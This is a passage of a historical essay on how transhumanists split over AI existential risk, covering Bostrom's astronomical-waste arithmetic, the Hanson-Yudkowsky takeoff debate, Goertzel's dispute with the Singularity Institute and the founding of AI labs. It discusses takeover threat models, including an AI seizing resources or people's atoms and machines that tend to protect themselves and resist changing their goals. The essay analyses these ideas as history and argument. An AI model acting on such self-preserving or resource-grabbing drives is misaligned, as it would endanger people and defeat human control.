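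Yudkowsky also still wanted to build an AI. The institute kept its original purpose, to create a Friendly AI, on its tax returns until 2006. In a message of 9 December 2002, which a reader quotes beneath *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he said he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, the route that Vinge had favoured. He offered to supply ideas if somebody provided at least a hundred million dollars a year and resolved the legal problems with the drug regulator. He wrote that the institute worked on AI because nobody took enough notice of human enhancement to fund it, while computers kept getting faster.

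## 2002 to 2014: why a vast future can argue for caution rather than haste

Yudkowsky grew cautious because he stopped trusting that a superintelligence would be good by default. In the same years Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, became cautious by considering how much could be lost. He expected at least as much from the future as most Extropians did. In his best-known argument, he starts from a future so large that every second of delay looks like a catastrophe, and concludes that safety should come before speed.

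### A transhumanist's list of disasters

In April 2001 Bostrom spoke about human extinction at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation for people interested in nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice for the institute's readers, he asked for comments on a longer version. The finished paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), came out in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Bostrom cited Ettinger on cryonics, Drexler on nanotechnology, and Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil on superintelligence. He thanked Hanson and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute for their comments, and Bill Joy for discussions. He also referred readers to an early version of Yudkowsky's text on Friendly AI for more on how a superintelligence might go wrong, so he and Yudkowsky did not reach their conclusions independently.

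Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal. Bostrom defined it by the fate of "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than of human beings, so a worthwhile civilisation of machines that outlived us might not count as a disaster. Because he counted permanent stagnation as a disaster, he could not simply recommend giving up technology.

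He listed the ways in which intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He added that nobody can learn to manage such a danger by trial and error.

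Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect us from them. He put superintelligence in the protective group, which may surprise readers of his later work. He thought that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that developing it early could help with the other risks, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 had relied on much the same reasoning, although Bostrom set no deadline.

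He was stricter about nanotechnology. He thought that if a laboratory built a machine that could make almost anything, and self-copying weapons were much easier to build than a defence against them, states would have to restrict the technology until they had a defence. As a last resort, he thought they should use force against a country that refused to join them, even if it had attacked nobody. Yudkowsky's much later proposal to bomb data centres in countries that defied a treaty has the same structure, with AI in place of nanotechnology.

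### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made a case for haste before rejecting it. Stars are pouring out energy that nobody uses. A civilisation with very advanced technology could live on that energy, so for every year that it fails to spread through space, people who could have lived never do. Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

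1. The supercluster contains roughly 10^13 stars.
2. Computers drawing on one star could perform about 10^42 operations a second, using technology that engineers had at least outlined.
3. A human brain performs about 10^17 operations a second or fewer, so one star could support 10^25 simulated people at once, and the whole supercluster 10^38.
4. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses about 10^38 lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29 a second.

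He also gave a lower estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could run a human mind. If about ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them. Each second of delay would then lose more than ten trillion lives, nearly a hundred times the number of people who have ever lived. When he wrote, fewer than two people were dying each second.

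Anyone who wants as many happy lives as possible therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry, because colonising space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity. Bostrom pointed out that this conclusion does not require utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. It is enough to think that an additional good life adds about as much value however many others there are, and that lives count equally whenever people live them.

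But Bostrom concluded that people should maximise safety instead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades. Such a delay therefore loses only a small fraction of the future that extinction would lose entirely.

Suppose the future lasts a billion years and is equally good throughout. A year's delay then loses a billionth of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds ten million years (1 per cent of a billion) to its expected length.

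Let T be the length of the future, s the chance of surviving to enjoy it without a delay, Δ the increase in that chance from waiting, and d the length of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if (s + Δ)(T − d) is greater than sT, that is, if d is less than TΔ/(s + Δ). For a future of a billion years, raising the chance of survival from 99 per cent to 100 is worth a delay of up to ten million years. Raising it from 50 per cent to 51 is worth nearly twenty million, because a delay loses nothing in the cases where everyone dies anyway. Bostrom's own figure was "over 10 million years".

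The number of lives drops out of this formula because it multiplies both sides equally, so the choice between speed and safety is the same whether the supercluster could hold 10^23 people or 10^38. The choice depends on how long the future lasts. With a billion years ahead, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it improves the chance of survival by one part in a hundred million. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

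Readers have accepted this conclusion so fully that the title phrase, "astronomical waste", has changed its meaning. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom used the phrase to mean the loss from delay, but writers now usually use it to mean the loss from extinction.

### How good and how long

Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, since a civilisation able to colonise galaxies could surely provide decent conditions, but such a civilisation might not choose to. *Better Futures*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than a tenth of what it could. If the figures are taken as exactly 80 per cent and a tenth, the expected value of the future is 8 per cent of what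 is possible. Removing every risk of extinction would raise this to 10 per cent, while making the surviving future twice as good would raise it to 16. This is a good reason to work on more than survival, but it doesn't support haste, because delaying by a decade to improve the future would still lose only a hundred-millionth of it. The argument for protecting the future does fail, however, if that future would be worse than nothing.

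The billion years are also an assumption. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, across a range of assumptions, people who think existential risk is high should place less value on reducing it. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in this century and in every later one. Humanity can then expect to last about four more centuries, because even if it survives this century, a later disaster will probably destroy it. Cutting this century's risk by one point adds about five years to that expectation, rather than ten million. A ten-year pause would have to cut the risk by about two points to be worthwhile. That is still a modest target for work on a technology that might kill everyone, but it is much larger than one part in a hundred million.

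Bostrom's defenders can reply that the danger is high now but will soon become very low, though Thorstad doubts this. They have a specific reason to expect this drop if they think a well-made superintelligence would remove most other risks. In that case, the vast future depends on somebody eventually building one, so they can argue for building it later and more carefully, but hardly for never building it.

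Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, finds three common errors in calculations of this kind. He concludes that correcting them might lower the value of preventing extinction enough to threaten the case for giving it priority. This is mainly a problem for someone deciding whether to spend money on preventing extinction or on fighting malaria. A much smaller safety advantage would be enough to justify building the same machine carefully rather than quickly.

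### Tiny chances of enormous good

If 10^38 lives are at stake, an action with one chance in 10^20 of saving them has an expected value of 10^18 lives. On paper, that beats the certain rescue of everyone now alive. Someone could use the same calculation to rank almost any project above feeding the hungry, and many people conclude that there must be something wrong with multiplying minute probabilities by enormous values. Bostrom's claim that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of colonising space outweighs any effect on its date is open to this objection.

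He could answer this objection in two ways. First, he did not think the danger was remote, and a person can refuse to act on one chance in 10^20 while taking a 25 per cent chance of disaster very seriously. Second, the number of lives cancels out when speed is compared with safety, so the comparison doesn't depend on how large that number is. The objection is much harder to answer if someone can change the risk by only a billionth of a percentage point and claims that this should take priority over every other good they could do.

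Other readers doubt that anyone can reason about so distant a future. One commenter on *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book, imagines a very rational monk who receives a true prophecy about life a thousand years later, and asks what the monk could usefully do for the people living then. The monk probably couldn't do much to improve their lives, but he could see that they would never exist if a plague killed everyone, and Bostrom's argument needs only that kind of knowledge. The commenter's doubt is a stronger objection to Bostrom's estimates of the number of future minds, because nobody knows whether those minds will be separate individuals who can be counted.

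### People who exist already

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that prevents them from having children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. Parfit asks whether this would be bad. The case is awkward for life-extension advocates because everyone in it gets what they had hoped for.

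On the impersonal view, people count equally whenever they live, and bringing happy people into existence has great value, so the choice could be the most harmful that anyone ever made. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist already or who will exist whatever we choose count, so the choice harms nobody. Supporters of this second view can say that someone who never exists can't miss anything. Opponents can answer that most of us think it wrong to create a person whose life would be nothing but misery, although that person doesn't exist beforehand either. Supporters who agree would need a further argument to show why possible misery counts but possible happiness doesn't.

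Bostrom did not try to settle this. He had noted in 2002 that if a good future must include the people now alive, then even a smooth arrival of advanced technology eighty years later would be an existential disaster, unless medicine or cryonics had saved them. Deaths from old age would already be part of that disaster. He called the underlying question a profound problem about value.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom worked out what each view implies. On a person-affecting view, if nobody now alive will live to see space colonised, extinction would be bad because it would take an average of perhaps forty years of life from each of six billion people. He put this huge loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be one important cause among several.

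He thought, however, that some people now alive might survive to benefit. Forecasts of technology had been so unreliable that he saw no justification for putting the chance below about 1 per cent. If success meant a billion years of life, even a 1 per cent chance would be worth ten million expected years to each of them. They could lose this by dying in a catastrophe, but also by dying of old age before the technology arrived. Someone who cares only about existing people must therefore balance the two dangers, and Bostrom thought this should lead them to emphasise speed. An impersonal utilitarian should choose safety whenever the two conflict. (Bostrom would make the case for existing people at length in 2026, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.)

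The person-affecting case for speed also depends on AI being the only way to save people from ageing. In *Superintelligence 27*, a summary from an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, the group's organiser points out that if other technologies gave people a reasonable chance of very long lives, they would no longer need to hurry towards AI to survive, and an AI disaster could take thousands of years of life from each of them. Success in anti-ageing medicine should therefore make people more careful about AI.

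### *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) brought the reasoning to a much wider public. The book became a Times best-seller though it was dense, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Bostrom had removed some of the transhumanist framing. For example, he avoided the word "singularity" because people used it in confused ways and it had acquired "techno-utopian connotations".

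The book opens with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to build their nests, look after their old and young, and watch for the cat. One sparrow suggests learning to tame owls before bringing one home. The leader replies that taming sounds very difficult, so they should find an egg first. Most of the flock flies off to look for one. Two or three stay behind to work on taming, which they find very hard without an owl to practise on. Bostrom dedicates the book to the doubtful sparrow and his followers. All the sparrows see how useful an owl would be, and they disagree only about what to do first.

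Bostrom also answered Vinge and Yudkowsky's argument that restraint is pointless because somebody will eventually build any possible technology. He observed that researchers often use this argument to oppose funding cuts but almost never to oppose increases, even though it implies that a government could save its money and let other countries do the work. He also argued that even if every possible technology arrives eventually, its effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. Vinge's argument did not account for this.

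He then re-examined his earlier reason for wanting superintelligence soon. Suppose, to use invented figures, that nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 30 per cent chance. If superintelligence comes first and makes nanotechnology harmless, humanity has a 70 per cent chance of survival. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both dangers, and its chance is 63 per cent. So it could be better for superintelligence to come first even though it is the greater danger.

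But the calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If the extra years let researchers cut the risk from 30 per cent to 20, the later date gives a 72 per cent chance and becomes the better one. Bostrom now thought the risk would probably fall a good deal over several decades. Researchers had only recently recognised the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and they had found most of the best ideas within the previous ten years, some of them while he was writing. He expected much more progress and hoped that people would become wiser and better at cooperating. He considered this a very strong reason against an extremely early arrival.

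His ethics had hardly changed since 2003, when he told utilitarians to maximise safety. That advice implies a slower pace only if time makes AI safer, which it doesn't do automatically. The reading group's summary lists one way time could make AI less safe. As computers improve, more powerful hardware may let people build machine intelligence by brute force, with less understanding of how it works, and may make its growth more abrupt. A pause during which nobody studied control could leave people worse off. If a delay did nothing for safety, the lives lost every second would become a reason to hurry again, even on the impersonal view.

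The other dangers also have to stay low while people wait. According to the same summary, Kenzi Amodei doubted that Bostrom could assume this. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of any civilisation spreading among them, so some step between the formation of a star and the colonisation of space must be extraordinarily difficult. If that step lies ahead of us, something usually destroys civilisations at about our stage. It probably isn't a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom feared, because one that conquered the galaxy would be as visible as its makers would have been. On this reasoning, waiting is riskier than it looks, and the dangers that precede AI deserve more attention than AI itself.

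A member of the group replied that an AI could destroy its makers without colonising anything afterwards. The difficult step may also be in our past. Bostrom had already suggested in 2002 that it might be the origin of life or the change to complex cells. The lack of any sign of other civilisations doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does mean that a low background risk has to be argued for rather than assumed.

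### Hope that can wait

Bostrom's own hopes had not shrunk. In the 2014 book, he estimated that the accessible universe could support at least 10^58 human lives as computer simulations. *Superintelligence 8*, another of the group's summaries, also reports this estimate. He wrote that if one tear represented all the joy in each simulated life, the tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia.

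The longer people hope civilisation will last, the more willing they should be to accept delay in exchange for a better chance of survival. If survival is otherwise nearly certain, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten years to someone who expects civilisation to last a thousand years, about ten thousand years to someone who expects it to last a million, and about ten million years to someone who expects it to last a billion. Hope for a vast future therefore does not logically lead to complacency about risk.

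This relation holds when delay would lose little of the hoped-for future. Delaying a billion-year future by a year loses a billionth of it, but nearly 1 per cent of the people alive in 2003 would die within a year. Someone who hopes to be rescued from ageing personally runs a similar risk each year of losing everything, however wonderful the rescue would be. Effective accelerationists, who also look forward to a civilisation among the stars, would later argue for speed, but the size of the future does not support that conclusion without a further premise.

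The argument also takes the probability of disaster as given. Someone who follows Bostrom's reasoning will still take too many risks if hope leads them to underestimate it. Bostrom (2009) complained that people had often used the future as a "projection screen for our hopes and fears" and had rarely tried to form correct beliefs about it.

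## 2004 to 2015: the movement divides over AI risk

By 2004 Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would be a disaster unless its makers first solved a very hard problem. Many people who shared his hope for very long lives and greatly enlarged minds knew his arguments and weren't convinced. Most of them accepted that AI could in principle wipe people out, but they disagreed with him about how suddenly a machine might surpass everyone else, and about whether it would have tolerable goals if its makers took ordinary care.

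### Kurzweil's merger

The best-known optimist was Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), he forecast that machines would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within 25 years and then far exceed it. He predicted that tiny robots in people's bodies and brains would greatly lengthen their lives, and that other such robots would overcome pollution and poverty. He expected an "intimate merger" of people with their technology.

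The book has a chapter on the promise and peril of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in which Kurzweil discusses a range of existential risks, the defences people could prepare, and the idea of relinquishment that Bill Joy had made famous. Its subheadings include "Totalitarian Relinquishment" and "The Inevitability of a Transformed Future". Kurzweil expected defensive technology to contain the dangers and people to become part of the new intelligence instead of facing it as a rival.

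If engineers build a superhuman machine before they can connect it to a brain, people will meet it as a separate being rather than merge with it. Even a merger would leave Yudkowsky's problem of getting the machine's goals right. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, quotes his forecast that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". If a mind grows a million-fold, the original brain does about a millionth of its thinking. Whether the enlarged mind still cares about what the person cared about will then depend largely on the goals of the added part.

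Kurzweil has changed his position very little. In *Time* in December 2014, he wrote of a "moral imperative" to realise the promise of AI while controlling the peril, and added that people had managed this before with other technologies. People had done so by making mistakes and correcting them, which Bostrom had argued is impossible with an existential risk. In a 2017 Wired interview, *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, he described moving from delight at the prospect of overcoming poverty and disease, to alarm at the possible destruction, and finally to an acceptance that people have a duty to continue. He recommended that others go through the same three phases. Fortune (2017) reported that he expected AI to do far more good than harm.

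In *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024), Kurzweil acknowledged that an AI general enough to stop an attack could also carry one out. This is awkward for his reliance on defensive technology, because building the defence also builds the weapon. He can still hope that defenders will have better machines than attackers, but he needs a reason to expect it. According to the review, he was even more confident than in 2005 that the singularity would arrive by mid-century.

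### Hanson's doubt about a sudden takeoff

Robin Hanson doubted that one machine could get so far ahead. He and Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until it is productive enough to "take over the world". Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

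Hanson then gave a real example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had understood computers, the most powerful invention of his century, before almost anyone else, and his skilled team was working on the right feedback loop. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have made much difference. He argued that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he saw no reason why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would be an exception.

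Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better software made Engelbart's engineers somewhat more productive but left their brains the same. An AI that redesigned itself, he argued, would be improving the designer too. He stressed what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains let our species dominate the world, while Engelbart's tools didn't do the same for his team. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs should gain more from their earlier successes than human teams with tools did.

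Their disagreement can be put in terms of a lead. Suppose that rivals can copy whatever the leading project does after six months. If the leader improves by 10 per cent a month, it will be about 1.8 times as capable as its rivals. If it doubles its ability every month, it will be 64 times as capable. The faster the improvement and the longer the leader can keep its methods secret, the more one project's goals matter to everybody else. Hanson expected modest improvement and leaky secrets. He thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions mainly because information had become harder to keep in, and he advised anyone who feared a single winner to encourage the things that spread success around. (Ten years later Yudkowsky's institute went the other way and made secrecy about its research the default.)

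Hanson's argument is stronger against a sudden takeover than against a bad outcome. Yudkowsky pointed out that a mind more powerful than all others could still be friendly if it had the right values. A thousand AIs of roughly equal power could also leave people with nothing if none of them cared about people, although people would have more time to notice and respond.

The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky had little to do with their hopes. The book includes a post by each about cryonics, Hanson's "We Agree: Get Froze" and Yudkowsky's "You Only Live Twice".

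### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel argued with the Singularity Institute but had also worked with it. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, paid to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, and for a time he held the title of the institute's director of research. The institute lost interest in OpenCog after a change of leadership. By 2010 some of the institute's supporters were commenting on Goertzel's blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail, and one compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust.

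Goertzel replied that October with *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010), an essay that IEET, a transhumanist think-tank, also carried. By the Scary Idea he meant the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe, or something close to it, will very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI was an existential risk. He could find no clear argument for the stronger claim, so he reconstructed one from four premises:

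1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably friendly design will very probably produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

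He agreed that the conclusion makes sense if the premises are true. He found the claim about random minds plausible, but he had told people at the institute for years that nobody was proposing to build one. He wanted to build a mind with a roughly human design and friendly-looking goals, and to bring it up with care. He thought human values were robust, because they had changed throughout history and would go on changing. He expected a hard takeoff only after a machine had very obviously matched the intelligence of a very smart human, and he expected fairly gradual progress until then. He had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff was to end well, and he believed that experiments with early AGIs would show which features mattered.

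His reply about random minds is good, but it leaves open whether builders can hit a target they only roughly understand. His argument about values is less convincing. Human values have changed over time, but people whose values change still have human bodies, needs and children, so we can learn little from this about what happens when a machine's values change.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would depend on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise, and on a precise definition of friendliness, which nobody has. He suspected that any efficient general intelligence would be somewhat unpredictable. His own GOLEM design might allow a proof, but it would need far too much computing power to build. He therefore proposed starting with artificial toddlers, robot maids and video game characters, and studying their ethics along with their thinking.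 Humanity could then decide with better knowledge whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies.

This plan takes danger seriously, but it works only if the early machines show signs of danger before they become uncontrollable. Goertzel had recognized the importance of such warning some years earlier. According to *SIAI critique*, when people on the mailing lists were arguing over Hibbard's objections to the institute, Goertzel suggested that their real disagreement was about how fast the singularity would develop.

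He also had in mind the people who die every day while waiting for beneficial AGI. He reversed the Holocaust comparison, writing that someone who avoids creating beneficial AGI because of speculative fears is "killing my grandma". But he had just said that he couldn't estimate the outcome of a hard takeoff. The unknown chance of disaster might be small enough to justify hurrying for his grandmother's sake, or large enough that hurrying would probably kill her too.

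On the forum LessWrong, one reader defended a more hopeful view with the economic theory of comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might gain by trading with them, because it couldn't do everything at once. Another reader, Nesov, answered that this theory compares trading with people to ignoring them, but a superintelligence could also take their resources. Suppose it would gain one unit of value by trading with a person and ten by using that person's land, energy and atoms. Trading would be better for it than ignoring the person, but taking everything would be better still. Humans rarely have this option with each other, so economists can usually leave it out.

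### The institute's reply

The institute was slow to answer. Michael Anissimov, who worked there, promised Goertzel a systematic argument but didn't produce one. In early 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, discussed the disagreement with Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). They began by agreeing that involuntary death is bad and technology can prevent it, that AGI is likely this century, and that it could be the best thing that ever happens to humanity or could destroy us.

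Goertzel complained that people at the institute made the extreme claim with confidence and retreated when he challenged them. In 2010 Anna Salamon of the institute spoke to a class that he and his father taught at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI not carefully based on a theory of friendliness would almost surely destroy humanity. When he pressed her for an argument, she eventually said that the risk wasn't zero, so it was better to be safe than sorry. He asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition.

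Muehlhauser emphasized the admission. He said that the view was common at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to work through the question and write an argument for whatever conclusion he reached.

They also argued about a hypothetical machine whose goal is to turn every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal and suspected that any real intelligence would drift away from it through contact with the world. Muehlhauser thought the machine would have no reason to change a goal it was achieving. He cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that sufficiently advanced AIs will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Goertzel thought this held only for separate AIs that competed with one another. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012),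 Muehlhauser denied that competition was necessary. He preferred Bostrom's version, in which survival and resources are useful for almost any goal; even a machine with no competitors would need matter to make images of Mickey Mouse.

Goertzel was right that the institute was more confident than its published arguments justified. But he admitted that he had no rigorous argument for his view of stupid goals either. He said he would give up his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity, but that if the choice was between his intuition and someone else's, he would probably follow his own. This puts the whole burden of proof on the people who want him to wait, even though going ahead could kill everyone if he is wrong. Waiting unnecessarily would delay some cures, perhaps for decades and with many deaths as a result.

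People could also reject the Scary Idea without being very optimistic about AI. Goertzel listed Hanson, Kurzweil and Bostrom among those who knew the institute's position and didn't share it, although Bostrom thought the danger was far from remote. His book *Superintelligence* later made the worried side's case in the careful, book-length form Muehlhauser was hoping for.

### Longevity and its donors

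Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher on ageing, proposed a way to extend lives that didn't depend on AI. His programme, SENS (Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence), aimed to repair the damage that builds up in the body with age. In the critical working paper *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) quotes his 2006 argument that over 100,000 people a day die of causes that almost never kill the young, so helping to cure ageing would save more lives than anything else. De Grey thought the number of healthy years at stake made this a better use of effort than even feeding the starving.

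Gleiberman compares this with the Singularity Institute's appeals to donors in 2002, in which the institute called the singularity the most effective known way to turn a given amount of money into good for the greatest number of people. Advocates of the two causes were asking for money in nearly the same terms. They also shared donors, above all Peter Thiel, who supported both de Grey's work and the institute. *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as key funders of the field's early years, and says Thiel apparently last donated to it in 2015.

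These gifts don't show that longevity advocates shared the institute's fear. De Grey's calculation counts the years people would gain from a cure and assumes that civilisation will last long enough for them to live those years. Kurzweil and Goertzel, who both wanted much longer lives, discussed the danger from AI but cited the cures as a reason to continue. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser hated death just as much and wanted more caution. Both camps wanted to escape ageing, so that wish alone can't explain which one a person joined.

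### Who kept the word "singularity"

For several years the two camps still spoke at the same conferences, the institute's Singularity Summits. Goertzel praised the institute for inviting speakers who strongly disagreed with it. The philosopher David Chalmers turned his talk at the 2009 Summit into a careful paper on the singularity, which Muehlhauser wished Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written ten years earlier.

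The institute's newer recruits, however, were coming from LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had started in February 2009 with his earlier blog posts on rationality as its initial material. The institute soon described the site as a key place for finding people, and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. LessWrong's readers could become worried about AI through essays on probability and bias, without ever having been Extropians.

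In his dialogue with Goertzel, Muehlhauser insisted that "we are not Kurzweil" and that the institute's claims didn't depend on Kurzweil's curves of accelerating progress. Goertzel thought the difference was smaller than it sounded, since anyone who expects a singularity this century needs some argument about the pace of technology. The institute then sold the Summit and the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded in 2008 to promote world-changing technologies. In 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That April, Muehlhauser announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research on Friendly AI.

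In the timeline, AI safety starts to separate from transhumanism in 2013. This is a fair description of the organisations but less accurate about the people in them, who had agreed with Goertzel only a year earlier that technology could abolish involuntary death and that people could improve themselves by merging with it.

### How worry helped to start laboratories

Shane Legg, who had questioned Yudkowsky's plan to solve friendliness first, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He had earlier won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute. When Google announced in January 2014 that it had bought the company, it also set up an ethics board for AI. According to the timeline, Legg, Hassabis, Thiel and Tallinn were believed to have influenced this process. People around the institute had thus helped create a leading AGI company, and may also have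 helped establish a safeguard for it.

OpenAI's backers expressed their fear of AI more openly. In October 2014 Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and then gave $10 million for research on AI safety. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December both men backed the launch of OpenAI, a laboratory to develop AI.

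A respectable argument for doing this is that if somebody will build the machine anyway, it may be better for a careful group to build it first. Suppose that each existing project has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and that a careful newcomer has a one-in-three chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it does. Its entry cuts the overall risk from 30 per cent to about 23. But a new competitor also gives everyone a reason to hurry. If the haste adds ten percentage points to each project's risk, the overall risk rises to about 33 per cent, above the original 30. In this example, the newcomer increases the overall risk if its arrival adds more than about seven points to each project's risk.

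Judging by the timeline, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably set off the rush among AI companies that followed, which supports the charge that worry about AI risk sped up AI development. But Google had already started its Google Brain team in 2011, and large companies had plenty of commercial reasons to compete. Donors who cared about safety also funded OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had made AI risk a priority the year before, granted it $30 million, eight times the $3.75 million it gave to Yudkowsky's institute.

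Hibbard (2005) had complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that Yudkowsky's theory of what goals a Friendly AI should have still discounted politics before the singularity. Even a good theory of an AI's goals doesn't determine who builds the AI or how much pressure they are under. The history of these companies also shows that a person's fear of AI can't be inferred from what they do about it, since Musk and Altman ranked the danger as high as they could and then helped to build AI.

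### Strategy or conviction?

Scholars differ on how a movement known for its optimism came to talk so much about catastrophe. Taillandier identifies three liberal ideas of history, mainly in American writings since the 1960s about cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence. She calls the corresponding pictures of the posthuman future Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. A companion essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions. These range from revolutionary change, through gradual improvement by the ethical use of technology, to preserving intelligence and civilisation against existential risks.

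The documents fit this quite well. More's first principle in 1996 was boundless expansion, and by 2002 Bostrom was concerned with what could end humanity's future. But the visions overlapped in time, and some people held more than one. Kurzweil published his most famous book three years after Bostrom's list of disasters, and Bostrom never gave up his hope for a vast future. What a movement writes may also change because new members join, such as LessWrong's, without anyone changing their mind. And describing the visions doesn't explain why someone gave up one for another. Yudkowsky says he changed his mind because of an argument about what machines optimise.

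Gleiberman argues that transhumanists talked about safety partly to make their aims respectable, admitting the technology's dangers in advance so that they could go on promoting it. The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism, had published a post called "The Disinformation Campaign of Transhumanist 'Caution'", and one of its bloggers mocked Anissimov for trying to make his name as the "responsible" transhumanist. Gleiberman's best evidence is a 2002 strategy paper by James Hughes, a leading figure in the World Transhumanist Association. Hughes advised transhumanists to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the new technologies safe and fairly shared, because this would win them public support. Gleiberman traces the same strategy into effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time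 available.

Hughes's paper shows that at least one influential transhumanist saw the advantage of talking about safety, but not that Bostrom or Yudkowsky were only pretending to be afraid. The donor appeals from 2002 are weak evidence for that part of her case, since the passages she quotes promise benefits and don't mention danger. She also reads Bostrom as saying that people should plan as if superintelligent AI will arrive within fifty years, because nobody can prove that it won't. In the sentence she quotes, he says only that the possibility "merits serious attention".

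According to Goertzel, who knew them well and disagreed with them, transhumanists at the institute expressed more fear of AI in private than in public. If the fear had been mainly a way to impress outsiders, they should have done the opposite. They told him in conversation and by email that his work would almost surely destroy humanity, while Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote in their academic paper only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could" destroy everything we value. Yudkowsky had also been warning fellow Extropians about indifferent machines in September 2000, on a mailing list where nobody could gain much respectability. Goertzel's account does suggest that the institute adjusted its message for academics, so strategy may have shaped how its members expressed a fear they really had.

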